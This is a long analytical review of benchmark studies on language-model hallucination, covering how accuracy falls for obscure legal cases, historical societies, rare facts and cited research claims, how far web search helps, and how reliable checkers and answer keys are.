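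Some of the failures may have other causes. The set includes 272 questions with images, and a model could know what an organ does but fail to recognise the organ in a photograph. If more of these questions are in the knowledge half, trouble reading images could widen the gap. Errors in the answer key would also widen the gap if they are more common in that half.

The results also don't show how often the models gave false answers, because "I don't know" gets the same score as an invented answer.

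### Why an easy test and a hard one don't make a curve

GPT-6 Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond. The tests differ in too many ways besides depth for these scores to be treated as two points on a depth curve. GPQA covers three sciences and offers four answer options, while HLE-Diamond covers many more fields and requires a written answer. GPQA has been public since 2023, so its questions may be in training text. Humanity's Last Exam, unlike GPQA, discarded questions because models could answer them.

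Guessing is easy to correct for. Someone who knows the answers to a fraction k of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96% therefore corresponds to knowing about 95% of the answers, so guessing hardly matters. It matters much more for a weak model that scores 40%, which corresponds to knowing only 20%. There is no similar formula for the effect of the filter, which depends on how closely a new model's gaps match those of the models used to select the questions.

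Specialist sources don't guarantee deep questions either. For *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write questions from 2,519 biomedical papers, then kept the 8,573 that made sense without the source paper. One asks how often cystic lymphangioma, a rare malformation, occurs in live births and where in the body it is most common. Models gave long answers, GPT-4o split these into single claims, and another model with web access judged whether each claim was true.

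On average, 94% of GPT-4o's claims were true. The figure was 90% for the version of Qwen 2 with 72 billion parameters and 76% for the version with only half a billion. A model that small can't store three quarters of what biomedical researchers know. But it could choose which claims to make, including very general ones, and the score left out replies such as "I don't know". Accuracy on this test is therefore a poor measure of whether a model could supply the particular figure a doctor needs.

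To measure the effect of depth, researchers have to ask the same kind of question about prominent and obscure subjects in one field, and grade the answers the same way. Court decisions suit this unusually well because courts have a clear hierarchy and keep good records.

### US case law, from the Supreme Court down

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked language models about US federal court cases. District courts hold trials, courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court is the final court of appeal. Textbooks and newspapers discuss many Supreme Court decisions, while most district court decisions interest few people besides the parties and their lawyers. The researchers randomly sampled cases from all three levels. They also measured each case's prominence by its place in the network of citations between cases.

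They wrote 14 tasks and sorted them by complexity:

- **Low:** whether a case exists, which court decided it, its citation, and who wrote the opinion.
- **Moderate:** whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, a quotation from the opinion, a case it cites, and the year in which a later case overruled it.
- **High:** whether two cases agree, and a case's facts, procedural history, later history, central legal question and holding (the rule that the court's decision establishes).

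A case citation is a very specific detail. The citation for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, is 347 U.S. 483, which gives the volume and page where the opinion begins. Stating the holding takes more legal training, but the holding is what people usually write about when they discuss a case.

Legal databases supplied the answers to most of the simpler tasks, so the researchers could grade many replies without paying a lawyer to read each one. For complex tasks without known answers, they asked a model the same question more than once and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be false. But a model that repeats the same false answer passes this check, so the method gives a minimum error rate.

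The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Across the tasks, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Errors were least common for Supreme Court cases, more common for courts of appeals cases and most common for district court cases. They were also more common for less prominent cases and generally for more complex tasks. Most models did no better than guessing when asked whether two cases agree.

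Two other patterns fit the idea that models recall what people write about most. The models did best on appeals cases from the influential Second and Ninth Circuits, which include New York and California, and worse on those from the middle of the country. Among Supreme Court cases, they made the most errors on the oldest and newest ones. When the models were trained, people had written little about recent cases, even important ones.

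This is stronger evidence for the effect of depth than a comparison of two unrelated tests, because the field, tasks and models stay the same while the cases change. But some of the advantage on Supreme Court cases could come from easier guessing. Every Supreme Court case has the same answer to the question of which court decided it, while a federal district court case could come from any of 94 courts. The Supreme Court also has only nine justices at any one time who could have written an opinion, compared with hundreds of district judges. Comparing more and less prominent cases within a single court avoids most of this problem, because the number of possible answers stays roughly the same.

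The question of whether a case exists has a different flaw. Every sampled case is real, so a model that always answers yes gets a perfect score without knowing any law. A model that succeeds on this task but fails on the holding may simply tend to answer yes.

The three levels of complexity also combine several sources of difficulty. A harder task may ask for a rarer detail, require more legal reasoning, or have more possible answers. Errors do increase from simple tasks to complex ones, but legal expertise alone can't explain the increase.

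The error rates are out of date, since all four models are from 2023. A new test of current models could use the same design, and it would take relatively little work because the databases already contain most of the answers. It should count abstentions separately, since current models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer.

### Historical societies

Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) built a history test, HiST-LLM, from the Seshat Global History Databank, where historians and trained research assistants have recorded facts about past societies, such as whether a state had a professional army or a particular kind of weapon. The test draws on 36,000 data points about 600 societies, from the Neolithic period to the Industrial Revolution, with more than 2,700 scholarly references.

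For each feature, a model had to choose one of four answers: the feature was present, experts infer that it was present, experts infer that it was absent, or it was absent. Separating direct evidence from inference makes the test harder. A model may be right that a society had no standing army but still choose the wrong answer about whether historians have evidence of the absence or infer it.

The researchers calculated accuracy separately for each of the four answers and averaged the results, a measure called balanced accuracy. A model that always chose "absent" would get 100% on the questions where that was correct and 0% on the other three kinds, for a score of 25%. The seven models scored between 33.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 46% (GPT-4 Turbo), so they had some specialist knowledge but were far from reliable.

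The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, as one would expect if they had been trained on less text about those regions. But models did better on earlier periods than on later ones, even though people have written far more about recent history. This may be because early societies are easier to reason about. For example, one can infer that a Neolithic village had no gunpowder without having read about that village. The age of a society is therefore a poor measure of how deep a question is.

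General knowledge can also lead a model to a wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo placed scale armour in ancient Egypt about 1,500 years too early. It may have learned that Egyptians eventually used scale armour, or that other ancient armies did, but not when it reached Egypt. This resembles the errors on dates, where models often get the broad outline of a life right but not the exact day.

HiST-LLM draws its questions from a systematic database, so it covers places and periods that few experts would think to ask about. But it checks the same list of features for every society, so it can completely miss knowledge that matters to specialists. A historian of Angkor, for example, might care more about how its reservoirs worked than about whether it had a given type of weapon.

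### High-temperature superconductors

Specialists can ask more open questions and judge the replies themselves. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) did this for cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists still disagree about why this happens. Experts in the field selected 1,726 papers covering its history and wrote 67 questions that require a deep understanding of that literature.

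The researchers gave the questions to six systems, some of which could consult documents. Experts rated each answer on whether it was balanced, complete, concise and supported by evidence. The two systems that worked from the selected papers did best overall, especially on completeness and evidence.

Many such questions couldn't be graded with a short answer key. Where experts disagree, a model could make only true statements and still mislead by presenting one theory as settled. It would get full marks on an ordinary closed-book test. The experts can catch this error when they rate answers for balance, but a layperson would probably miss it.

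But this design measures something different from factual recall, since a concise answer may be true and still get a low mark for leaving out an important experiment. All 67 questions are also at about a researcher's level, so the results don't show how quickly the systems' performance falls between undergraduate and specialist questions. A panel could measure this by writing questions about the same materials at several levels, such as what a superconductor is, what distinguishes a cuprate, and which measurement first revealed a particular phase. It would have to rate all the answers by the same standards.

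### Do experts have to be there from the start?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that bringing in experts only to check a finished test isn't enough. People outside a field don't know which distinctions matter in it, so they may write questions and choose measures that overlook them. Norman and colleagues say they learned this through difficult experience.

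Their case study had 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political consultant with a doctorate in political science helped write the voting questions and answered them. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public sources, and a physician answered them. The researchers compared the experts' answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, using 12 automated measures that contribute to a total hallucination score.

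Two of those measures explain most of the results. One reflects how densely an answer makes factual claims, and a high value raises the hallucination score. The other reflects how much an answer refers to evidence.

| Field | Answers from | Density of factual claims | References to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Political expert | 10.71 | 1.54 |
| Voting | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.60 | 0.57 |
| Medicine | Physician | 14.93 | 0.00 |
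| Medicine | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.97 | 1.78 |

On voting, the expert's total score was better than the model's, 9.2 against 11.0 (lower is better). In medicine, the physician scored considerably worse than the model. His answers contained many claims and no references, because doctors don't usually cite studies when they talk to patients. He told the researchers that he would cite medical school if he had to cite something.

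Norman and colleagues rightly conclude that this ranking is absurd, but it mainly shows that the measures were bad. An answer can be dense with true claims, and one that mentions several studies can still be wrong. Even an expert who had helped write the medical questions would have scored poorly if he had answered them in the same way.

Norman and colleagues also count unqualified statements that lack adequate sources as hallucinations, even if they are true. By that definition, much of what an experienced doctor tells a patient would be hallucination. Tests of factual reliability need to count false statements separately from unsupported ones, or they will reward models for adding references whether or not their answers are correct.

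The case study also can't isolate the effect of involving experts early. The two groups of questions differ in subject as well as in who wrote them, and voting rules are set by law while a diagnosis is often uncertain. Each field also had only one expert. A fairer test would have several physicians help design one set of medical questions and only review another, then check which set better predicts the errors doctors find when patients use the models.

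A narrower version of the argument has better support. Experts can tell researchers when a question has several acceptable answers, when a missing detail changes the answer, and when a seemingly small error could hurt someone. It makes sense to ask them before writing thousands of questions, since fixing a flawed template takes much less work than fixing every question made from it.

### Cost and narrowness

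Norman and colleagues put the rate for medical, legal and scientific consultants at several hundred dollars an hour. Suppose a team wants 100 questions at each of five depths in one field. If each question takes one expert three hours to write and two others an hour each to review, the 500 questions take 2,500 hours and cost $750,000 at $300 an hour. Covering the 42 topics in AA-Omniscience the same way would cost about $31.5 million.

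Norman and colleagues reply that such costs are tiny compared with those of training a leading model, and that many teams can share the questions for years. The first point is convincing for large AI companies but not for a university group. The second is only partly right, because the answer to an anatomy question may stay correct for decades, but the question stops being useful for comparing models once most models answer it correctly. Leading models reached that point on GPQA Diamond in less than three years.

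Publishing questions can also shorten their useful life, because they can end up in training data. Norman and colleagues want tests to be open so that anyone can check and repeat them, but Artificial Analysis removed the public questions from AA-Omniscience when it revised the test. It now bases 60% of its overall index on tests with private questions or answers. A compromise is to publish the full method and a sample of the questions while keeping most of them private, though outsiders then have to trust that the private questions are equally good.

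Prizes are cheaper than hourly fees. Prizes for Humanity's Last Exam averaged $200 per question in the final set, and contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. But the prizes went to questions that models failed. A project to measure a depth curve would have to pay just as well for good easy and medium-difficulty questions, which bring less prestige and are less fun to write.

Paying for expert questions doesn't keep them from being narrow, because specialists tend to ask about what they work on. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that expertise in one field may be of little use even in a closely related one. A question about the heart that a cardiologist considers basic may be far beyond most patients, and a panel of cardiologists may never think of the confused or half-informed questions that patients ask.

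Experts may leave out questions that patients would ask, which is the opposite risk to the one Norman and colleagues describe. In the case study, researchers who were not doctors wrote medical questions such as whether joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers mean that someone has psoriatic arthritis. A worried patient would type something quite close to that, but an expert trying to write a precise question with one correct answer might well have rejected it. Non-experts can help suggest questions, as long as experts decide what a good answer would be and how much a wrong one matters.

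## Whether web search removes the decline

Most of the results so far come from closed-book tests, but many chatbots can now search the web. A model can then answer a question about a fact it never stored, as long as some page states the fact, the search finds that page and the model reads it correctly. Search seems to remove most of the decline for short facts about rare subjects, but it works much less well for exact details from long documents.

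### Early experiments with retrieved text

Two of the studies that first measured the closed-book decline also tested retrieval, in which a separate program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues first tested the best possible case, giving GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. The usual pattern reversed, with the models doing best on the questions that had the fewest relevant documents in their training data, as people had when they could see the text. Questions about rare subjects are probably simpler on average once the reader has the right passage.

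In practice, a program has to find the passage. The team used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the models the top three paragraphs. Accuracy rose at every level of rarity, again most for rare facts. BM25 found the answer slightly less often when the fact was rare, so a small part of the decline now came from the search rather than the model's memory.

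Using a larger model instead of search looked impractical. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a closed-book model would need more than a quintillion parameters, millions of times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found that retrieval could also reduce accuracy. The researchers added one Wikipedia paragraph to each PopQA question, chosen by BM25 or by Contriever, a neural network trained to find relevant passages. With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters did better than the much larger GPT-3 answering from memory. But on popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without the extra paragraph.

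Contriever raised GPT-3's overall accuracy by 7 points. It corrected the answers to 17% of the questions and spoiled the answers to another 10%. The published figures also imply how much depended on whether the paragraph contained the answer:

| Paragraph from Contriever | Share of questions | GPT-3 from memory | GPT-3 with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 42% | about 51% | about 84% |
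| Does not contain the answer | 58% | about 22% | about 10% |

An unhelpful paragraph therefore cut GPT-3's accuracy by about half. This explains why the harm showed up on popular subjects, where the model answered more questions correctly without the paragraph.

As a remedy, the researchers retrieved text only for subjects below a certain popularity, with a separate cutoff for each relation. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. When paired with BM25, GPT-3 used retrieval for 40% of the questions, while the smallest models used it for nearly all of them. The cutoff is another way to locate the point where recall fails, and it also moved towards rarer subjects as models grew.

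### Short-answer tests near their limit

Search has since brought scores on SimpleQA close to the maximum. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-4o with search answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-thinking with search answered 95.1% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without search or thinking, correctly answered about a fifth of the questions in a cleaned-up version of the benchmark.

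About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong. A system that always gave the true answer would therefore score about 97%, only two points more than GPT-5-thinking.

SimpleQA doesn't sort its questions by depth, but a score of 95.1% limits how steep any decline can be. Even if all the errors fell in the deepest fifth of the questions, accuracy there would still be about 75%.

SimpleQA suits search unusually well because each question has one short, indisputable answer. A model that has trouble recalling the date of a Gold certification can easily copy it from a page that lists it. But many questions people ask a doctor, a lawyer or a librarian need a longer answer drawn from several documents.

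### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test such answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and the rest are modelled on California bar exams. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical questions from published guidelines. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir, and one asks for five Scala libraries that perform a particular networking task.

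Another language model plays the user. After each of the first two answers, it reads the conversation so far and writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, the researchers ran 100 conversations per field and sampled up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims. A judge model searched for each cited source and read its full text where possible. A claim passed only if the source existed, the citation was correct and the source fully supported the claim. The claim error rate is the share of sampled claims that failed. The judge's verdicts mostly matched those of human annotators.

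For coding, the judge graded whole answers instead. An answer failed if it told the user to install or import something that doesn't exist, or if it used an invented function or option.

Under these strict rules, a true statement about a court case fails if the citation gives the wrong page, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. The rates therefore measure how often a claim's citation failed to fully support it, which is more often than claims were false. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* overstates the result when it describes Claude Opus 4.5 as giving incorrect information in nearly a third of cases.

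### Results with and without search

The researchers tested two models with search. They left Gemini out of this test because the judge couldn't open the links its search returned, and they left out the open-weight models because those had no built-in search.

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
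| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Without search, the average error rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for the full-size GPT-5. These averages are hard to interpret on their own because they combine the share of faulty claims in three fields with the share of faulty answers in coding.

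The benefit of search also varied widely by field. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 both improved greatly in research and medicine. With search, however, GPT-5.2's error rate rose by 2 points in law and Opus 4.5's rose by 3 points in coding, though differences that small could easily be chance.

Extra thinking reduced GPT-5.2's errors in law more than search did. Without search, its error rate was 46.4% with thinking turned off and 25.7% at the highest effort, which is lower than either model's rate with search at the default effort. The rate didn't fall steadily, rising from 28.8% at low effort to 33.5% at medium. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every effort level.

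Longer thinking also led both models to cite more sources. GPT-5.2 cited 920 different sources in its legal answers at high effort and 647 with thinking off. Each extra source gives the model another chance to make a mistake, which may be one reason more thinking doesn't always lower the error rate.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, the details are wrong, or the source is real but doesn't support the claim. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions are supposed to have answers that don't change over time.

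Fan and colleagues published separate rates for these two failures only for research questions. The "content" failures include nearly all of the bad references, because the judge can't confirm a claim from a source that it can't find. Subtracting the bad references from all failures leaves the claims with a real but unsupportive source:

| Model, research questions only | Bad reference | Real reference, claim not supported | Claim supported |
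|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

With web search, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gave far fewer bad references. The share of claims that cited a real source that did not support them halved for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for GPT-5.2.

When GPT-5.2 cited a real source, it still represented that source more accurately with search, but it cited many more real sources and so had more chances to misreport one. The source supported the claim 34% of the time without search and 51% with it. For Opus 4.5, the figure rose from 26% to 76%.

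Opus 4.5's content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, and its reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. Content failures fell more in percentage points, by 54 compared with 32. The Decoder's claim that they fell much less than reference failures is true only in relative terms, where the drops were 65% and 82%.

Most of the failures that remain with web search come from misreporting sources. On research questions, such errors account for about three quarters of Opus 4.5's remaining failures and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2's.

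Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because a paper's title appears in many places online, while its detailed findings often appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. The models may therefore have found the right paper, retrieved only a summary, and generated the remaining details without a source.

The choice of sources probably also affects the error rate, because a general statement backed by an encyclopedia is easier to get right than a specific finding from a paper. Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT did, while GPT cited research papers more often, so some of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from making shallower claims. A reader who needs a particular figure from a particular paper could see an error rate higher than 30%.

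### Errors in later answers

In law, research and medicine, error rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes because each new answer is based on the whole conversation. In research conversations, models later repeated some of the incorrect references from their first answer, from 4% for DeepSeek's reasoning model (16 of 433) to 20% for GPT-5.2 without thinking (34 of 166).

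Most of the wrong references didn't reappear, so repetition probably explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also be deeper than the opening ones. In law, for example, the model playing the user is prompted to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same follow-up questions in new conversations, without the earlier answers.

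Coding errors became less common in later answers. Coding conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then turn to a single function or bug, which leaves less room for invented code. A narrower question can therefore be easier if the conversation already contains most of the information needed to answer it.

### Little-cited papers

Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Comparing error rates between the two halves could show how rarity affects answers with search, but Fan and colleagues don't report the rates separately.

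The comparison might not have shown much anyway, because a question based on an obscure paper isn't necessarily obscure. One of the research questions is about how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. Any textbook on the subject covers this, so the source paper's citation count makes little difference.

A separate experiment compares little-known things with invented ones. It has 350 short questions, including some about papers with fewer than 50 citations and artworks from local galleries. One asks for the DOI (permanent identifier) of a study with six citations about COVID-19 plasma donors. Other questions use the same templates for papers and artworks that don't exist.

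The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the real ones. This supports the idea that slight familiarity makes a model more likely to guess. It's also compatible with the correlation PhantomBench found between abstention on invented concepts and abstention on rare ones. The experiment includes no famous papers or artworks, so it can't show whether false answers peak at moderate depth.

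With thinking, GPT-5.2 abstained much more, especially on little-known items, while DeepSeek's model abstained less. This could matter for search too, because a chatbot that decides when to look something up may not search if it is wrongly confident in its answer.

### Which part of the curve search flattens

Search reduces the decline for rare subjects most when the answer is short and a page states it. The early experiments show this directly, and SimpleQA suggests that little of the decline remains in newer systems. Search can't help if no accessible page has the answer, as may be true for some of the *LLMpedia* subjects without a Wikipedia article.

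The decline with specificity is more persistent, at least when the detail is deep inside a long document. HalluHard shows that many errors remain when models have to support detailed claims, but it doesn't measure the decline because it has no matching set of easier questions.

Its coding results allow a rough comparison by depth. All 17 model configurations made fewer errors in Python than in Elixir, a much less widely used programming language. Search didn't narrow this gap. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate fell from 30% to 11% in Python and from 35% to 18% in Elixir, while Opus 4.5's rose from 20% to 22% in Python and from 23% to 32% in Elixir. With only about 150 answers per language, the gaps are too imprecise to show whether search widened them.

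Fan and colleagues expect more computation and better reading of sources to reduce errors in detailed, cited claims. The forecast about reading is plausible, since opening PDFs is an ordinary engineering problem. The models in HalluHard date from 2025, so newer ones may already make fewer of these errors. Fan and colleagues are less optimistic about little-known facts, which they consider intrinsically difficult because new ones keep appearing. The SimpleQA scores suggest that search already handles many obscure facts well once someone has published them.

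## Checking answers that few people can verify

A test question is useful only if someone can tell whether an answer is right. For a deep question, checking may require an expert, a hard-to-find document, or both. Test designers can avoid the problem by choosing questions that are easy to check, but these tend to be shallower. If they keep the harder ones, checking mistakes can look like the model's mistakes.

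### What SimpleQA's rules exclude

Wei and colleagues required every SimpleQA question to have a single indisputable answer. Question writers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites.

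These rules allow rare subjects and exact details, such as the date of Carrie Underwood's Gold certification. But they exclude facts found on only one website, matters experts dispute, and anything that takes a paragraph to explain. They would also exclude a question about which mutation lets influenza resist oseltamivir, because more than one does. If the second annotator can't find the answer by searching, the question is usually dropped.

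SimpleQA questions ask for obscure, specific facts but rarely require specialist training. Wikipedia is a source for about four in five of the questions, and a third of the answers are dates.

### Who can spot a false answer

Non-specialists scored poorly on GPQA even with web access, which shows that access alone doesn't make someone an expert. Recognising a false answer might be easier than producing a true one. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues tested this with health questions in *MEDHALU*. They assembled 2,077 answers and had GPT-3.5 make about three quarters of them faulty, by contradicting established facts, failing to address the question or contradicting themselves.

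Thirty people with a degree in health or medicine and thirty without one judged a sample of 500 answers, with a little over two minutes for each. The table shows their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty answers they caught and the share of sound answers they accepted. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts, based on a health website | 84% | 75% | 67% |
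| Consumers, about medicines | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| Consumers, sent to the US National Library of Medicine | 58% | 54% | 53% |

Experts did better than laypeople on all three sets, but neither group did much better than guessing on the questions sent to the library. Many of the questions aren't deep. For example, one is about what causes pneumonia, and the false answer is cold weather. Laypeople would presumably do worse on deeper questions, such as those about drug-resistance mutations.

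Some of the experts' apparent errors may be reasonable judgements, because the labels record what GPT-3.5 was told to write. For example, one answer to a question about the damage hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken eardrum only advises care and warns that the chemical is harmful. It is labelled faulty because it doesn't answer the question, but a doctor might well accept it.

Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can't be higher than the rate of agreement, yet the experts' accuracy was 59% to 81%. Either the figures come from different comparisons or one of them is wrong.

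The results for models are outdated, since GPT-4 was the strongest one tested. Its scores on the paper's main measure rose by about six points when the prompt included an expert's reasoning about the answer. But an expert's reasons for rejecting an answer may simply reveal the verdict.

### Checking claims with a search engine

To check long answers, researchers often use a program called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). A language model first splits the answer into single claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query based on what it has found. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

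SAFE checks claims using only the snippets that a search engine shows under each link. This works for facts that encyclopedias state prominently, but a snippet often leaves out details from a table, a footnote or the middle of a paper. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a claim cited a physics review on how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could affect a rare decay. The review covers this effect, but SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the review only in general terms. A vague snippet can also appear to confirm a false claim.

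The judging system that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard opens the sources. For each claim, a model plans up to five rounds of searching and stops when it has enough evidence. In each round, the system fetches up to two web pages and one PDF, then picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, for a judge model to assess. If the judge model doesn't reach a verdict, another model with web search takes over.

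To test this system, two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took around ten hours, or about five minutes a claim, because they had to understand the papers first. HalluHard samples up to 4,500 claims per model in law, research and medicine, so checking one model's claims by hand at that pace would take up to about 375 hours.

| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
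|---|---|---|
| The two postgraduates with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the postgraduates | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the postgraduates | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the postgraduates | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge agreed most often with the postgraduates on whether a source supports a claim, but the sample is small. The percentages are consistent with 87 matches out of 99 claims for HalluHard's judge and 81 for SAFE, a difference of only six claims. The 99 claims also appear to be only those on which the two postgraduates agreed. All three systems would probably do worse on the disputed claims if the right verdicts were known.

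Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's accuracy. On HalluHard's research questions, 75% to 97% of claims failed when models had no search. If claims in the ten answers failed at a similar rate, a judge that rejected every claim could have agreed with the postgraduates about as often as SAFE did.

Most disagreements between the postgraduates about content arose because one wanted the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. HalluHard's judge had the same difficulty. It rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added sample questions for physics teachers that the book doesn't contain. It could also be too strict about references, rejecting one because the article ended on page 645 instead of 644.

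Fan and colleagues also had someone review 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. Reviewing an existing verdict is a weaker check than reaching one independently, because people tend to accept a plausible explanation.

### Why "no support found" doesn't mean "false"

One of those legal claims cited a 2003 decision by a US appeals court. HalluHard's judge found the opinion online but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers, so it counted the claim as a hallucination. The human reviewer confirmed the citation was correct. Under its rules, the judge doesn't penalize the model for a page that won't load, but does for a source it can't identify.

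Scoring a model by the share of its claims that a checker can support penalises true claims about obscure subjects, because their sources are harder to find. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true for both famous and obscure subjects. If a checker finds support for 95% of the true claims about famous subjects and 60% of those about obscure ones, the share of supported claims is 76% for famous subjects and 48% for obscure ones.

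Giordano and Razniewski measured how much BeQu misses by using at most 20 web documents per subject. For 100 subjects, they collected up to 200 documents and had a language model judge which facts were new. On average, the first 20 documents held 55% of the information in the first 50 and 41% of the information in all 200.

Many true facts about a subject are clearly missing from the reference texts, but that doesn't mean BeQu would fail to confirm 59% of true claims. Models tend to list prominent facts, which are more likely to be in the first 20 documents, and some of the extra information is probably irrelevant or wrong.

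A checker can also miss a fact that the texts contain. Giordano and Razniewski gave their judge the reference facts as if a model had listed them. It confirmed 91.5% of those from Wikipedia but only 56.2% of those from other websites, partly because its retrieval system had picked the wrong passages. When they made Wikipedia facts false by swapping in details from other subjects, it confirmed 2.2%. A "supported" verdict was therefore much stronger evidence that a claim was true than a failure to find support was that it was false.

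BeQu reduces this problem by counting contradicted facts separately. Across all 20 models, the retrieved passages contradicted 11.5% of the listed facts and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2%. Counting both groups as errors would roughly triple the apparent error rate. One fact in the second group placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, while the passages mentioned only Kolkata. A reader would need to know that Rajarhat is part of the Kolkata area to see that the two are compatible.

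### Answer keys get worse with depth

Short-answer tests avoid open-ended searching by fixing the answers in advance, but those answers can be wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's finished questions, and 56 of the answers didn't match the key. Fifteen were grading mistakes, and 13 were the annotator's own slips, such as misreading a source. The other 28 pointed to problems with the questions or the key, so Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

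Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify driving or flying distance. For others, reputable websites disagreed, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. The true error rate could be higher than 3%, because an annotator who consults the same mistaken page will confirm the mistake. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a later 1,000-question version made to deal with incorrect answers, repetitive questions and an uneven mix of topics.

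Audits of Humanity's Last Exam found far more problems. *HLE-Verified* passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the revised or uncertain questions had wrong answers, because some revisions corrected only the explanation or notation, and the reviewers were deliberately cautious about subjects where answers are hard to settle.

After the reviewers revised the questions, eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average overall and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, these gains suggest that about a quarter of the questions had such faults. This may be an overestimate, because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence for their revisions, which could have moved some of the revised answers closer to the ones models usually give.

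Wikidata, the source of many automatically written questions, also becomes less dependable for obscure subjects. Li reports that 33% to 46% of candidate questions covering varied kinds of facts about such subjects failed a separate web check. About 12% of the Wikidata questions in the three deepest tiers had ambiguous names. One asked when "Putnam" was founded without saying which Putnam.

The type of fact mattered a great deal:

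| Fact in Wikidata | Share that passed the web check |
|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Founder | 75% |
| Sculptor | about 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Headquarters | 25% |

The individual percentages are rough because there were only about 120 checks in total. The errors often have an obvious cause. For some bronze sculptures, Wikidata lists the foundry that cast them instead of the artist. It also listed Los Gatos as the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, years after the company had moved to San Jose.

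Before this audit, all the Wikidata questions in Li's two deepest tiers were about founding years. Founding years are among the more dependable facts in the database, but a test limited to them is a poor measure of other knowledge. After the audit, the two tiers covered 16 kinds of facts.

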